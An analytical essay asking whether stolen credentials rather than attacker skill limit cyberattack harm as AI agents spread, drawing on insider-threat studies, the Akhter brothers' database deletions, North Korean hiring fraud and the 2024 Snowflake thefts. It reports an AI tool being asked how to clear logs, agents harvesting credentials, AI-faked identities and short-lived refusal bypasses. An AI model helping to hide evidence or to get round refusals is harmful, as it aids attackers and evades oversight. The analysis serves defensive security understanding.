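# When credentials rather than expertise limit the harm an attacker can do

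## Skill, access and what limits an attacker

Most computer systems that hold anything valuable require a login. To steal from or damage one, an attacker needs both expertise and access, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions that an outsider lacks. For most of the history of computing, the expertise was rare. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, now provide much of it to anyone who asks. If expertise stops being rare, something else has to limit attackers, and access is a likely candidate.

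The question has practical weight, because organizations issue access and can take it away again. Nobody can cancel an attacker's skill.

### What an attack needs

An attacker needs a motive, skill, access to the target, time and, if the aim is money, some way to turn a break-in into cash. To some extent, one of these can substitute for another. A skilled attacker needs less time, and an attacker with money can buy access from someone who already has it.

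In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculated expected yearly harm by multiplying a similar list of factors, namely the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They built models of nine kinds of attack and estimated how AI changes each factor. AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained most of the rise. These results are informed guesses, because human experts supplied estimates for only one of the attack models and language models were used in place of experts for the rest.

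An attacker can gain access by four routes. They can present a valid credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity. They can exploit a software flaw, which may let an outsider in or give a user more rights than the developer intended. They can deceive someone into granting access, for example by posing as a colleague on the phone. Some attackers already have access as employees or contractors. These routes can overlap. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password has used deception to get a credential, and a flaw in a server may expose the keys stored on it.

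### One login, from morning to resignation

An accountant works at a firm that keeps its invoices in a cloud service. When she types her password, the service checks that she is who she claims to be, which is called authentication. Her firm requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password, so she also enters a code from her phone. A passkey, a login key that stays on her device and works with only one website, would be safer because a fake login page cannot collect it.

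Once she is in, the service gives her browser a token, a credential that grants access for a set time and purpose. The browser sends it with every click, so she doesn't have to log in again until it expires. If her computer is infected with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions, whoever receives the stolen data can use her token without logging in. The service may not require the code from her phone, because she has already entered it.

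Authorization determines what a user may do after the service has recognized her. She might be allowed to read and upload invoices, for example, but not to delete the archive or add other users. Giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs is called least privilege. It limits the harm from a stolen token, because the thief can do only what the token's owner could.

Software also uses credentials to log in. For example, a firm's bookkeeping program might fetch new invoices every night with an API key, a secret string that lets one program use another's services and often stays valid until someone cancels it. The program has a machine identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than to a person. The program has no phone on which to receive a login code. If the firm uses an AI agent to sort invoices, the agent will need credentials as well,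 either its own or a person's.

When an accountant resigns, the firm should cancel her password, her tokens and any keys she created. This is called revocation, and if the firm forgets to do it, those credentials will still work after she leaves. If she copies the customer list on her last afternoon to sell it, she is an insider, someone who misuses access that an organization gave them. Login checks won't stop her, because her credentials are genuine.

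An attacker who has none of these credentials might look for a flaw in the cloud service that lets them bypass the login. The worst kind is a zero-day, a flaw the service's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Once inside one system, an attacker may be able to move to others connected with it, which is called lateral movement. For example, a key left in a shared folder may give access to the payroll system, and something in payroll may give access to the bank connection.

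### The binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input in shortest supply, so the amount of harm attackers do changes only when the supply of that input changes. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which input that is.

Suppose usable credentials are in circulation for 200 organizations, and 40 skilled attackers can each handle two break-ins a year. They hit 80 organizations and don't have time to attack the other 120. If defenders halve the credentials, leaving enough for 100 organizations, the attackers still hit 80, so a large and expensive clean-up has prevented no break-ins. If AI agents then raise the attackers' capacity to 10,000 break-ins a year, the attackers can hit all 200 organizations, and halving the credentials would halve the harm.

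| Organizations with usable credentials | Break-ins attackers can handle | Organizations hit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The number of organizations hit is min(*C*, *K*), where *C* is the number of organizations with usable credentials and *K* is the attackers' capacity. Murray and colleagues' model multiplies its factors instead, so halving any factor always halves the harm. With a minimum, reducing the larger quantity has no effect until it falls below the smaller one. In the scenario with 40 human attackers, defenders would have to remove 60 percent of the credentials before removing more would protect any organization. Credentials become the limit as soon as capacity passes 200, which the 40 attackers would reach at five break-ins each, and raising capacity from 200 to 10,000 adds no harm.

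The example is greatly simplified. It counts every organization equally, assumes attackers can get in only with a credential, and keeps the stock of credentials fixed while attackers work through it.

Something like the case in the first row of the table has happened, though. According to Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, two criminals hired a programmer to test leaked logins against private code stores and obtained more than 100,000 working credentials. They ranked the organizations the credentials belonged to by website popularity and chose Uber, which they breached in 2016. They had time to use one other set before they were arrested. Halving the number of credentials would have made no difference unless the half removed happened to include a set they used.

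Security researchers more often talk of bottlenecks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck as any stage of an attack that poses significant hurdles to the attacker. This is a looser notion, since several stages can be hard at once. But the paper also distinguishes two kinds of AI help that fit the example well. Capability uplift lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, so the 40 attackers become 400. Throughput uplift makes attacks faster and more numerous, so two a year becomes twenty. Either kind alone raises *K* but not *C*.

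### The Five Eyes warning and Schneier's reply

By mid-2026 governments were treating the rise in attackers' capacity as imminent. On June 22 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a joint warning from six senior cyber security officials of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). They wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. They predicted that the strongest models would exceed the industry's expectations within months rather than years.

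The officials asked organizations to expose fewer systems to the outside, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, tighten identity and access controls, and rehearse for break-ins. On identity, they wanted strong authentication, limits on who can reach critical systems, and regular reviews of permissions. They conceded that none of this advice was new.

Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on security, called the advice excellent and said that security professionals had been giving it for decades. He was interested in why it had become more urgent. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, and that computers separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The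 claim was partly bravado, but it rested on skill. The "script kiddies" whom such hackers looked down on had little skill and ran tools that other people had written. As those tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. AI continues this trend much faster, because a model can break into a network and steal data with little direction.

Schneier's deeper worry is who these new attackers are. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He credits their long training, which instils a moral code along with the knowledge. People who get the ability without the training belong to no such profession and are not bound by its norms. This is a point about motive, since the few people who used to have the skill mostly did not want to do harm.

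He sees no way to keep the ability contained. Companies can make their models refuse harmful requests or report the users who send them, but people can run open models without these limits on their own machines. Removing the dangerous knowledge would also remove the knowledge needed to find and repair flaws. His remaining hope is to use AI for defense, and he expects the world to be more volatile.

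Part of Schneier's argument goes further than the evidence supports. He calls the open models "just as good" as the leading closed ones, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still describes a gap between them in cyber capability. Refusals also seem to hinder attackers more than he allows. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies what members of underground crime forums write about AI, and reports complaints that a method for getting round a model's refusals seldom works for more than a week. The gap and the refusals give defenders time to prepare, but they don't refute his argument.

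Schneier does not separate access from ability. When he writes that AI can hack into a network, he treats getting in as part of what the AI supplies. Anyone who thinks credentials will limit the harm has to consider the two separately.

### Three premises

The case for credentials as the binding constraint rests on three claims.

1. AI agents supply the skill that an attack needs.
2. They do not supply the access to the same degree.
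3. Identity systems, the software and procedures that issue and check credentials, can refuse those who lack access.

The argument needs all three assumptions. If agents do not supply the skill, the attacker's capacity stays near 80 and there are more than enough credentials. If agents supply access as readily as skill, the number of credentials grows from 200 along with capacity and never becomes the limit. If identity systems let strangers through anyway, lacking a credential does not stop the attacker.

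Recent news about attackers' skill mostly supports the thesis. In early 2026, an unskilled operator used commercial AI to break into firewalls. By November, Sabin (2026) was reporting in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that widely available tools help hackers breach corporate networks within hours.

The claim about access is weaker. In September, a financially motivated attacker used a team of autonomous agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, as The Hacker News reported in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). If agents can keep obtaining credentials at that rate, it is hard to call credentials scarce. Murray and colleagues also estimated that AI helps attackers more with gaining initial access to a system than with most other steps.

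Security people have long stressed credentials, but for a different reason. Schneier (2016), in *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector*, reported the view of Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, that stealing a valid credential is easier and less risky than exploiting a flaw, even a zero-day. A decade later, the consultancy PwC warned that attackers increasingly "log in rather than break in", as TechInformed reported in *PwC says identity is the main cyber battleground as AI speeds attacks*. These remarks show that credentials are popular with attackers, not that credentials are scarce. If anything, Joyce's point that they are easy to steal suggests they were plentiful.

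### What else might be scarce

One rival view is that software flaws will replace credentials as the way in. In the invented example, if flaws open another 300 organizations to the same agents, the attackers hit 500, and halving the credentials spares 100 of them, a fifth instead of a half. If the flaws open the same 200 organizations that the credentials do, halving the credentials spares none. Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to reduce the effort needed for the stages of an attack that used to take time and expertise. Their leading example was the search for zero-days, which can take experts months. So the same AI skill that is supposed to make credentials the limit may also let attackers get in without them. In the breach figures for 2026, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as a way in.

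Others think attackers are limited by the last step of the attack, getting paid. The classic statement of this view, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), starts from the rule that US banks must refund customers all but at most $50 of what a thief takes from their accounts. A bank can afford this only if it can reverse any transfer that requires just a password, since customers could otherwise move their own money, claim it was stolen and collect the refund. The thief therefore needs a "mule", who receives the stolen money in an ordinary account and forwards it by a route that nobody can reverse. Suppose the thief sends a mule $9,000, and the mule keeps $900 and wires on $8,100. The bank then discovers the fraud and takes back the $9,000. The customer has lost nothing, and the thief has gained $8,100 at the mule's expense.

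Mules are hard to recruit, and most can be used for only one transfer. By one industry estimate, there were up to 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule. Florêncio and Herley concluded that because the shortage of mules limits theft, reducing the number of stolen credentials might not reduce the harm at all. They confined this claim to US consumer bank accounts. It does not apply to attackers who want to spy or destroy, because they have nothing to cash out. Florêncio and Herley also thought that hackers intent on destruction could leave us much worse off.

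Hughes and colleagues support a version of this view with evidence up to mid-2026. Members of the forums they studied had always had ready-made scripts, so a lack of coding skill had never held them back, and AI coding tools mostly helped those who were already competent. In a typical 2026 thread, someone announces a finished AI-assisted project and then complains that it makes no money. This is decent evidence about small-time crime, but the forums are open to anyone, and closed gangs and state hackers do not discuss their work there.

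The last rival view is that skill still matters, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. In a trial with 157 participants, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found that access to 2025 chatbots mostly made no statistically significant difference to who completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder tasks, with or without AI. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that agents available in April 2026, given prompts that contained no real security knowledge, solved each of the same tasks in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Unlike many real systems, the test systems had no defenders monitoring them.

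Skill matters more when the target is larger and messier. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses) each spent eight hours attacking a practice network. All of them got into its outer zone. Of the 20 who worked with an AI agent, 13 got results on the internal network behind it, compared with 3 of the 20 who worked unaided. The agent running alone never got that far, although it found more weaknesses than the average unaided human. A tester without AI had the best individual score.

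So human judgment still helped in November 2026, at least alongside DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it seldom refused security work. They ran the agent alone only once, and a stronger model might not have needed the help. But skill can be useful without being what limits an attacker. Going from 3 testers to 13 is more than a fourfold increase. The same increase would take the 40 attackers in the invented example from 80 break-ins a year to almost 350, but they have credentials for only 200 organizations.

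## Insiders: people who already hold the access

Employees who want to harm their employer don't have to break in, because they already have a login, permissions and probably some guidance on where to find things. Insider crime is therefore the closest thing to an experiment in which everyone has access and skill varies. We would expect technical staff to do nearly all the damage if skill were the limit, and clerks to do a lot of it too if access is enough.

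### Clerks and administrators

The most detailed evidence is more than twenty years old. It comes from a study of insider cases from 1996 to 2002 by the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

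In *Insider Threat Study*, Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance, committed by 26 people. Fifteen were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. In 87 percent of the incidents, the insiders used simple commands available to any legitimate user. Only 9 percent involved a script or program, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had scanned the systems for weaknesses beforehand.

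In one of the frauds, two credit union employees deleted bad marks from customers' credit reports and invented good ones in return for payment. Their job was to update those reports, so they already had all the permissions they needed. The losses passed $215,000.

A second *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of sabotage in several sectors, mostly information and telecommunications. The perpetrators seem quite different from those in the first study.

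| | Banking and finance, 23 incidents | Sabotage, 49 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Held a technical job | 23% | 86% |
| Had administrator access | 17% | 57% when hired |
| Still authorized at the time | 78% | 43% |
| Used simple methods | 87% | 61% |
| Main motive | money (81%) | revenge (84%) |
| Did not consider the consequences | 65% | 85% |

The two columns are not exactly comparable. The studies used different definitions of simple methods, and four of the 49 sabotage cases came from banking and finance and are presumably the same four that appear in the first study. The 23 percent figure is also doubtful, because it would mean six people, but Randazzo and colleagues write elsewhere that only four insiders held technical jobs and that those four committed all the sabotage.

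### Why fraud took less skill than sabotage

Insiders need little technical skill to commit fraud because their employer's systems can already carry it out. A credit union's software is built to change credit reports, and it processes a false change the same way as a true one. The fraudster does need to know how the business works, such as who approves what and when the auditors come. In 70 percent of the banking cases, the insiders exploited, or tried to exploit, weak rules and procedures. One told the researchers that "the end of the year was really hot", so he planned around the audit calendar.

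Sabotage usually involves something outside any clerk's job, such as deleting the only copy of the software that runs a factory. A system administrator at a defense manufacturer gathered that software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the backup tapes. After the company fired him, a program he had left behind deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

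Technical jobs come with permissions as well as expertise, so job titles cannot show whether administrators commit sabotage because they know how or because their accounts allow it. Among the saboteurs, 57 percent got administrator access when they were hired and another 33 percent got some other privileged access, so nine in ten had at some point held more power over the systems than an ordinary user.

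The methods suggest that permissions mattered more than expertise. In 61 percent of the sabotage cases, the insider did nothing more sophisticated than issue user commands, exchange information with others or exploit weak physical security. A graphic artist who had built his company's website vandalized it from outside the office on the day he learned he would be suspended. Other cases required expertise. An employee of a financial company, angry about his bonus, planted a program that, after he quit, deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers.

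Most of the saboteurs (59 percent) had left their employer before they attacked. In 26 percent of cases the employer had failed to cancel the person's access, and in another 31 percent the employer had cancelled it before the attack. The insiders whose access had been cancelled had lost one credential but still had others, so their attacks are consistent with the idea that credentials limit harm. In a third of all cases the insider used someone else's username and password, and in a fifth the insider used an account he had set up without permission. Some knew the password to an account that several colleagues shared.

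One credit union fired an administrator and promptly disabled his account, but it forgot about his remote connection through the firewall and didn't change the master password. He took the system down for three days. Revoking access works only if it covers every credential the person holds or remembers, and the employer may not have a complete list of them.

Both studies drew their cases from press reports, court records and the Secret Service's own files. Clumsy insiders are easier to catch, so the true share of cases involving simple methods is probably lower than 87 percent. Both studies also covered only people who had done harm, so they don't measure how many others had the same access and did not misuse it.

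Ordinary access is still enough for some kinds of harm. An employee in the children's services department of Herefordshire Council, in England, presumably had to open records as part of his job. Over four days he opened about 490 records on relatives and acquaintances and downloaded 94 documents, including medical records and social workers' reports. In July 2026 a court gave him a suspended sentence, as SC Media reported in *Council worker sentenced for accessing sensitive family records* (2026).

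### Insiders in recent breach figures

Insiders account for a small share of known breaches. Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services, attributes 3 percent of breaches to "privilege misuse" in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The term refers to people abusing access they legitimately hold. The figure was 7 percent in the 2025 edition and 8 percent in the 2024 edition.

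*Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of the same report by the security company Positive Technologies, attributes a larger share of attacks, 12 percent, to people inside the organization. That figure includes accidents, which have no bearing on what a malicious employee can do.

Over the three editions in which insiders' share of breaches fell from 8 percent to 3, Verizon's category for system intrusions grew from 36 percent of breaches to 61. That growth would shrink the insiders' share even if the number of insider breaches had stayed the same, so the fall does not show that employees have become more honest.

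Insiders are also hard to notice, because their misuse looks like normal work. Randazzo and colleagues pointed out that most intrusion-detection tools are not designed to catch someone issuing ordinary commands from his own account. Customers noticed 35 percent of the banking cases, often before anyone responsible for security did. All of these figures cover only cases that somebody detected and reported.

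### The Akhter brothers

A recent American case comes closer to isolating the effect of access, because two men with the same grievance tried to log in at the same moment and only one succeeded.

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter are twins who worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, among other crimes. CyberScoop reported in *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* that Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024 after background checks that covered seven years, too short a period to include the convictions.

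The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an Opexus customer that insures bank deposits, required its own check on one of the brothers before he could work with its data. According to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), FDIC officials discovered the brothers' records and warned Opexus that both men were insider threats. Opexus fired them in an online meeting on February 18, 2025.

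The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of the next hour. At about 4:50 p.m. Opexus disabled Sohaib's account and his remote connection. Five minutes later he tried to get into the company's network and failed. Muneeb tried, found that his own access still worked, and told his brother. By 4:56 Muneeb had locked other users out of one agency's database and ordered its deletion. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, which held freedom-of-information records and sensitive investigative files.

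At 4:59, three minutes after the first deletion, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. At 5:44 he asked a similar question about the logs on a Windows server. The indictment alleges more broadly that the brothers turned to AI whenever they did not know the database commands they needed, but the two questions it lists are both about hiding evidence.

The AI added little, because Muneeb had begun deleting databases before he asked it anything, and the deletions depended on a working login and permission to delete. Help with the logs could have hidden who was responsible, but investigators still reconstructed the afternoon almost minute by minute, including the questions he typed. He also had technical skill of his own. Prosecutors say he later wrote scripts to try stolen passwords on a hotel chain's website.

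The brothers had the same employer, similar criminal convictions and the same reason for revenge, and nothing suggests that Sohaib could not have used the same AI tool. The difference at 4:55 was that Opexus had cancelled Sohaib's access but not his brother's. This is a single case, and Sohaib had less reason to look for another way in once his brother was connected, but a cleaner comparison is hard to find outside a laboratory.

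Opexus has admitted that it handled the firings badly and says it helped its customers restore their data. It also made an authorization mistake, because a single employee's account could delete dozens of government databases. Least privilege would have limited the damage even with the login left active.

Revoking the brothers' access promptly would have saved the databases that afternoon, but they had already taken other information. On February 1, more than two weeks before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and gave it to Muneeb. The password was later used to access the person's email account, according to HUD OIG, the US housing department's inspector general, whose office assisted the investigation.

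The indictment alleges that Muneeb also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. Many of the owners had reused their passwords elsewhere, and he got into hundreds of email accounts. He was still trying airline, hotel and bank accounts in December 2025, almost ten months after Opexus fired him. Cancelling an employee's login does not disable other people's credentials that the employee has copied.

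Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing firearms. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page for possible victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026.

### North Korean workers hired under false names

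The Akhters used AI after they had access, but some North Korean IT workers use it to get access by being hired. They apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under invented or stolen identities, and those who are hired receive a login like any other employee.

In March 2026 Microsoft described how one such group, which it calls Jasper Sleet, uses AI to "get hired, stay hired, and misuse access at scale". The group uses AI tools to suggest names and email addresses that suit a given nationality, and to pick out the skills a job posting asks for so that the résumé can match. It has used a face-swapping app to put its workers' faces on stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews.

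AI continues to help after the worker is hired. It translates messages, drafts replies to colleagues, answers technical questions and writes bits of code, so the worker can keep up even in an unfamiliar field. *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026), by the investigations company Nisos, warns employers that some of these workers are their "top performers". Nisos says that they work through "laptop farms", where local accomplices look after the equipment, and that a suspected North Korean worker applied to Nisos itself. Nisos and Microsoft both sell protection against this kind of fraud and have a reason to stress the danger, though Microsoft also says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with it.

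Multi-factor authentication and passkeys would not help here, because they cannot verify that an employee is who he claimed to be when he applied. Employers check that during hiring, and in this case the check depended partly on documents, faces and voices, all of which AI can now fake.

Jasper Sleet is a problem for the second premise of the argument for credentials, that AI supplies skill more readily than access, because here the same tools supply both. A worker who gets AI help with the language, the interview and the code ends up with a valid account that the employer issued willingly.

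Fraudulent hiring is a slow way to collect credentials, however. Each hire takes an application, an interview and a person to do the job, often with an accomplice to look after a laptop. The autonomous agents reported in September took thousands of credentials within hours. Fraudulent hiring is more attractive to someone who wants lasting access to a particular company, or just the salary. Microsoft thinks these operations are probably about revenue. A worker who is there for the money has a reason to avoid sabotage, because it would end the pay.

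### Motive and the fear of being caught

Most people with access never misuse it, and this holds even if the data are poor. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), so the 3 percent involving misuse is about 660 cases. If the true number were a thousand times larger because most misuse goes unnoticed or unreported, it would be 660,000 cases, compared with the hundreds of millions of people who log in to something at work.

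Insiders already have access, and the banking study suggests that many of them also have all the skill they would need to do harm. Most of them have no wish to, so lack of motive seems to be what limits the harm they do, and an AI tool that gives them more skill should change little.

Restricting access can reduce the risk from insiders more than the risk from outsiders who have many stolen credentials. Suppose a company lets 1,000 employees delete its customer database, and one employee in 1,000 would ever want to. It should expect one saboteur. If it restricts the permission to 100 people, the expected number falls to 0.1. The risk falls by 90 percent even though the company does not know who the saboteur is, provided that malicious employees are equally likely to be in any job. An outsider with surplus credentials can respond to the same cut by using one that still works, but a malicious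 employee generally has only his own account or a colleague's.

Grievances also tend to start at an identifiable time. A specific event or series of events triggered 92 percent of the sabotage cases, and in 47 percent the trigger was the end of the person's job. Employers often know in advance when a job will end, so they can cancel access before the dismissal meeting.

AI could change this by widening what an unhappy employee can do. The clerks in the banking study committed fraud, while sabotage came from technical staff, perhaps because the clerks' accounts allowed nothing more. Microsoft reports that attackers who have already broken in use AI to study accounts and permissions and look for ways to gain higher ones. An aggrieved clerk could try the same. The Akhter case doesn't test this, since Muneeb already had the permissions he needed.

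Fear of punishment is harder to assess. In both of the older studies, most insiders had not thought about the consequences for themselves. The Akhters had good reason to think about them, because in 2015 a court had sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years. At 5:14 p.m. on the day of the deletions, Sohaib said that the authorities would probably raid the place. According to the prosecutors' timeline, Muneeb continued the deletions for more than half an hour after that.

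A study of offenders, however, leaves out anyone who was deterred by the risk. Some of the offenders did respond to the danger of being caught, like the man who avoided the audits. Another, who had attacked his former employer's system, told the researchers he would not have done it if he had foreseen the consequences. He could no longer pass a background check, and the first result in a search for his name was about the crime.

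An employer knows its employees' names and addresses, and system logs helped identify the culprit in 74 percent of the banking cases. Most employees also have a salary and a reputation to lose. Schneier credited professional training with keeping doctors from becoming poisoners, and having a job may have some of the same effect on employees.

Insider crime can prove only so much about AI, because it shows that people with access need little skill. The argument for credentials depends on a different claim, that highly skilled people can do little without access, and this does not follow from the first. Sohaib's failed login slightly supports that second claim. So do the saboteurs who got back in after their employers cut them off, since many of them used another credential.

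The low rate of insider crime offers no reassurance about credentials used by someone or something other than the employee. An AI agent working under an employee's login has no career to protect. A thief who buys the login is unknown to the employer and may live beyond the reach of any court. He also sought out the login, so he already has the motive that most employees lack.

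## Snowflake customers, 2024: old passwords and no second factor

Unlike a malicious employee, the men who stole data from Snowflake's customers in 2024 had no login to start with, so they collected logins that other criminals had stolen, some of them years earlier. Once inside, they mostly used the databases as any customer would.

Snowflake is an American company that stores other companies' data in the cloud. Hackers stole data it held for customers including AT&T, Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and one of the largest school districts in the United States, according to The Record's *Canadian man pleads guilty to Snowflake hacks that led to 165 breaches*.

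### How the thieves got in

In June 2024, Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, put the number of affected organizations at about 165, as SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reported. Mandiant traced every case it worked on to a customer's stolen credentials and found no evidence that the thieves had got in by breaching Snowflake itself.

Most of the passwords came from infostealer malware. According to Mandiant's figures in The Stack, at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the thieves used had credentials exposed before the campaign, with the oldest exposure in November 2020. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. A contractor often works for several companies, so one infected laptop can expose logins to all of them, frequently with administrator rights.

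The passwords worked because the customers did not require MFA, had no network allow lists (which accept logins only from approved locations), and in many cases had not changed their passwords. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reported that some passwords had gone unchanged for as long as four years.

With MFA, a stolen password alone would not have been enough to log in. Regular password changes would have disabled the old passwords, though not one stolen the week before. An allow list would have blocked logins from the thief's own computer even with the correct password, but it is awkward for a company whose contractors work from home.

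Mandiant investigated with Snowflake, which had an interest in blaming its customers. Another security firm, Hudson Rock, had published a post saying that the thief got in through a Snowflake employee's login. Snowflake disputed this, and Hudson Rock deleted the post and later suggested that Snowflake had threatened it with legal action. The later guilty pleas fit Mandiant's account better.

### AT&T's losses, the ransom and the sentences

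The thieves took the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. The records show who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. AT&T paid a $370,000 ransom in bitcoin, according to *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026), an article on Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's cybercrime site.

The payment did not settle the matter. Canadian police arrested one of the thieves, Connor Moucka, on October 30, 2024. Immediately afterwards, an accomplice calling himself Kiberphant0m posted what he claimed were the AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Kiberphant0m was Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier who had been serving in South Korea. Authorities arrested him that December.

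In September 2026 a judge sentenced Wagenius to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay victims $294,978. Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faced at least two years in prison. His sentencing was set for October 27. A third man charged over the thefts, John Binns, is reportedly free in Turkey. Sources told Krebs on Security (2026) that he has become a Turkish citizen, which would protect him from extradition.

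The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports that the group collected over $2.5 million in ransoms and that Moucka personally made at least $495,000. It puts the victim companies' losses at over $9.5 million, not counting any losses to their customers.

### What the thieves had to know

The attackers had to know which companies kept valuable data in Snowflake, find logins for those companies' accounts, and write database queries to locate and copy what they wanted. They used Snowflake's own web page and command-line program, a standard database tool, and one program of their own for looking around an account. They did not need to discover a software flaw, write an infostealer or work their way through a company's network. Mandiant concluded that the campaign did not depend on any "particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique,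 or procedure".

Moucka and Binns were experienced hackers, though. *Unlikely trio linked to hack of AT&T data, attempt to sell it* (Murphy and Heinzl, 2025) reports that Moucka had dropped out of high school, but Krebs on Security describes him as a software engineer who had been involved in breaches since at least 2020. Binns had admitted taking part in a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the data of at least 76 million people. The case shows that experienced hackers, free to choose their method, found old passwords good enough, but it doesn't prove that a novice could have done the same.

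Wagenius later tried nearly the opposite approach, seeking AI help when he had very little access. Prosecutors say that in September 2025, while in custody, he used other inmates' email accounts to ask someone outside to query a commercial AI tool for a list of known Windows flaws and working code for each. He said he was looking for weaknesses to report to the prison service. Prosecutors knew of no evidence that he had worked out how to use any of the flaws on the prison service's systems.

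The oldest password had been exposed for more than three years when the Snowflake thefts began. The companies had escaped theft for that long mostly because criminals had not noticed them. According to Krebs on Security, hackers learned only at the end of 2023 that many large companies kept huge amounts of customer data in Snowflake behind little more than a username and password. They then searched criminal markets for Snowflake logins.

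Once the attackers had noticed the opportunity, credentials may well have become the limit on the harm they could do. Mandiant found hundreds of Snowflake customer logins that infostealer malware had exposed since 2020. About 165 organizations were affected, so the attackers seem to have used a good part of these logins, although one organization can account for several. Customers with no exposed login, or with multi-factor authentication switched on, were not easy targets, however much time the attackers had.

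The Snowflake case is hard to fit into a simple ranking of skill and access, because attackers first lacked the attention to go through logins that had already been stolen. An AI agent that can read through millions of old logins and work out what each one opens would let attackers use more of them without stealing any new ones.

### How infostealers supply the market

An infostealer usually arrives in a phishing email, a malicious advertisement or a pirated program. It sends the criminal a file, called a log, with one person's logins to everything from a streaming service to an employer's network. The infected computer doesn't have to belong to the employer, because browsers that sync passwords between devices can put a work password on a home computer.

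Criminals sell these logs and share them openly, so a login can stay in circulation for years, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). An attacker can search the logs for cloud accounts or for logins to a particular service. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* reports that the security firm Flashpoint counted 1.8 billion credentials stolen in the first half of 2025, a ninefold increase on the previous six months.

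Initial access brokers get into a company's network and sell that access to someone else, who may use it to steal data or demand a ransom. This is a separate product from a raw login, which may be out of date or open nothing of value, whereas a broker has already done at least some of the checking.

### What the prices suggest

If access were already what limited the number of break-ins, attackers with time to spare would bid against one another for it, and its price would rise to a large part of what a break-in earns. In the invented example with 40 human attackers, credentials for 120 of the 200 organizations go unused, so nobody would pay much for another set.

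Ordinary stolen data is cheap. SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* (2026) puts personal records such as phone numbers and addresses at around $1 to $4 and payment cards at roughly $5 and up, because supply has outgrown demand. DarkOwl also finds that prices at the bulk end of the market are falling, and warns companies that a correct username and password is no longer meaningful evidence of identity. Both firms sell monitoring of criminal markets, but higher prices would suit their business better.

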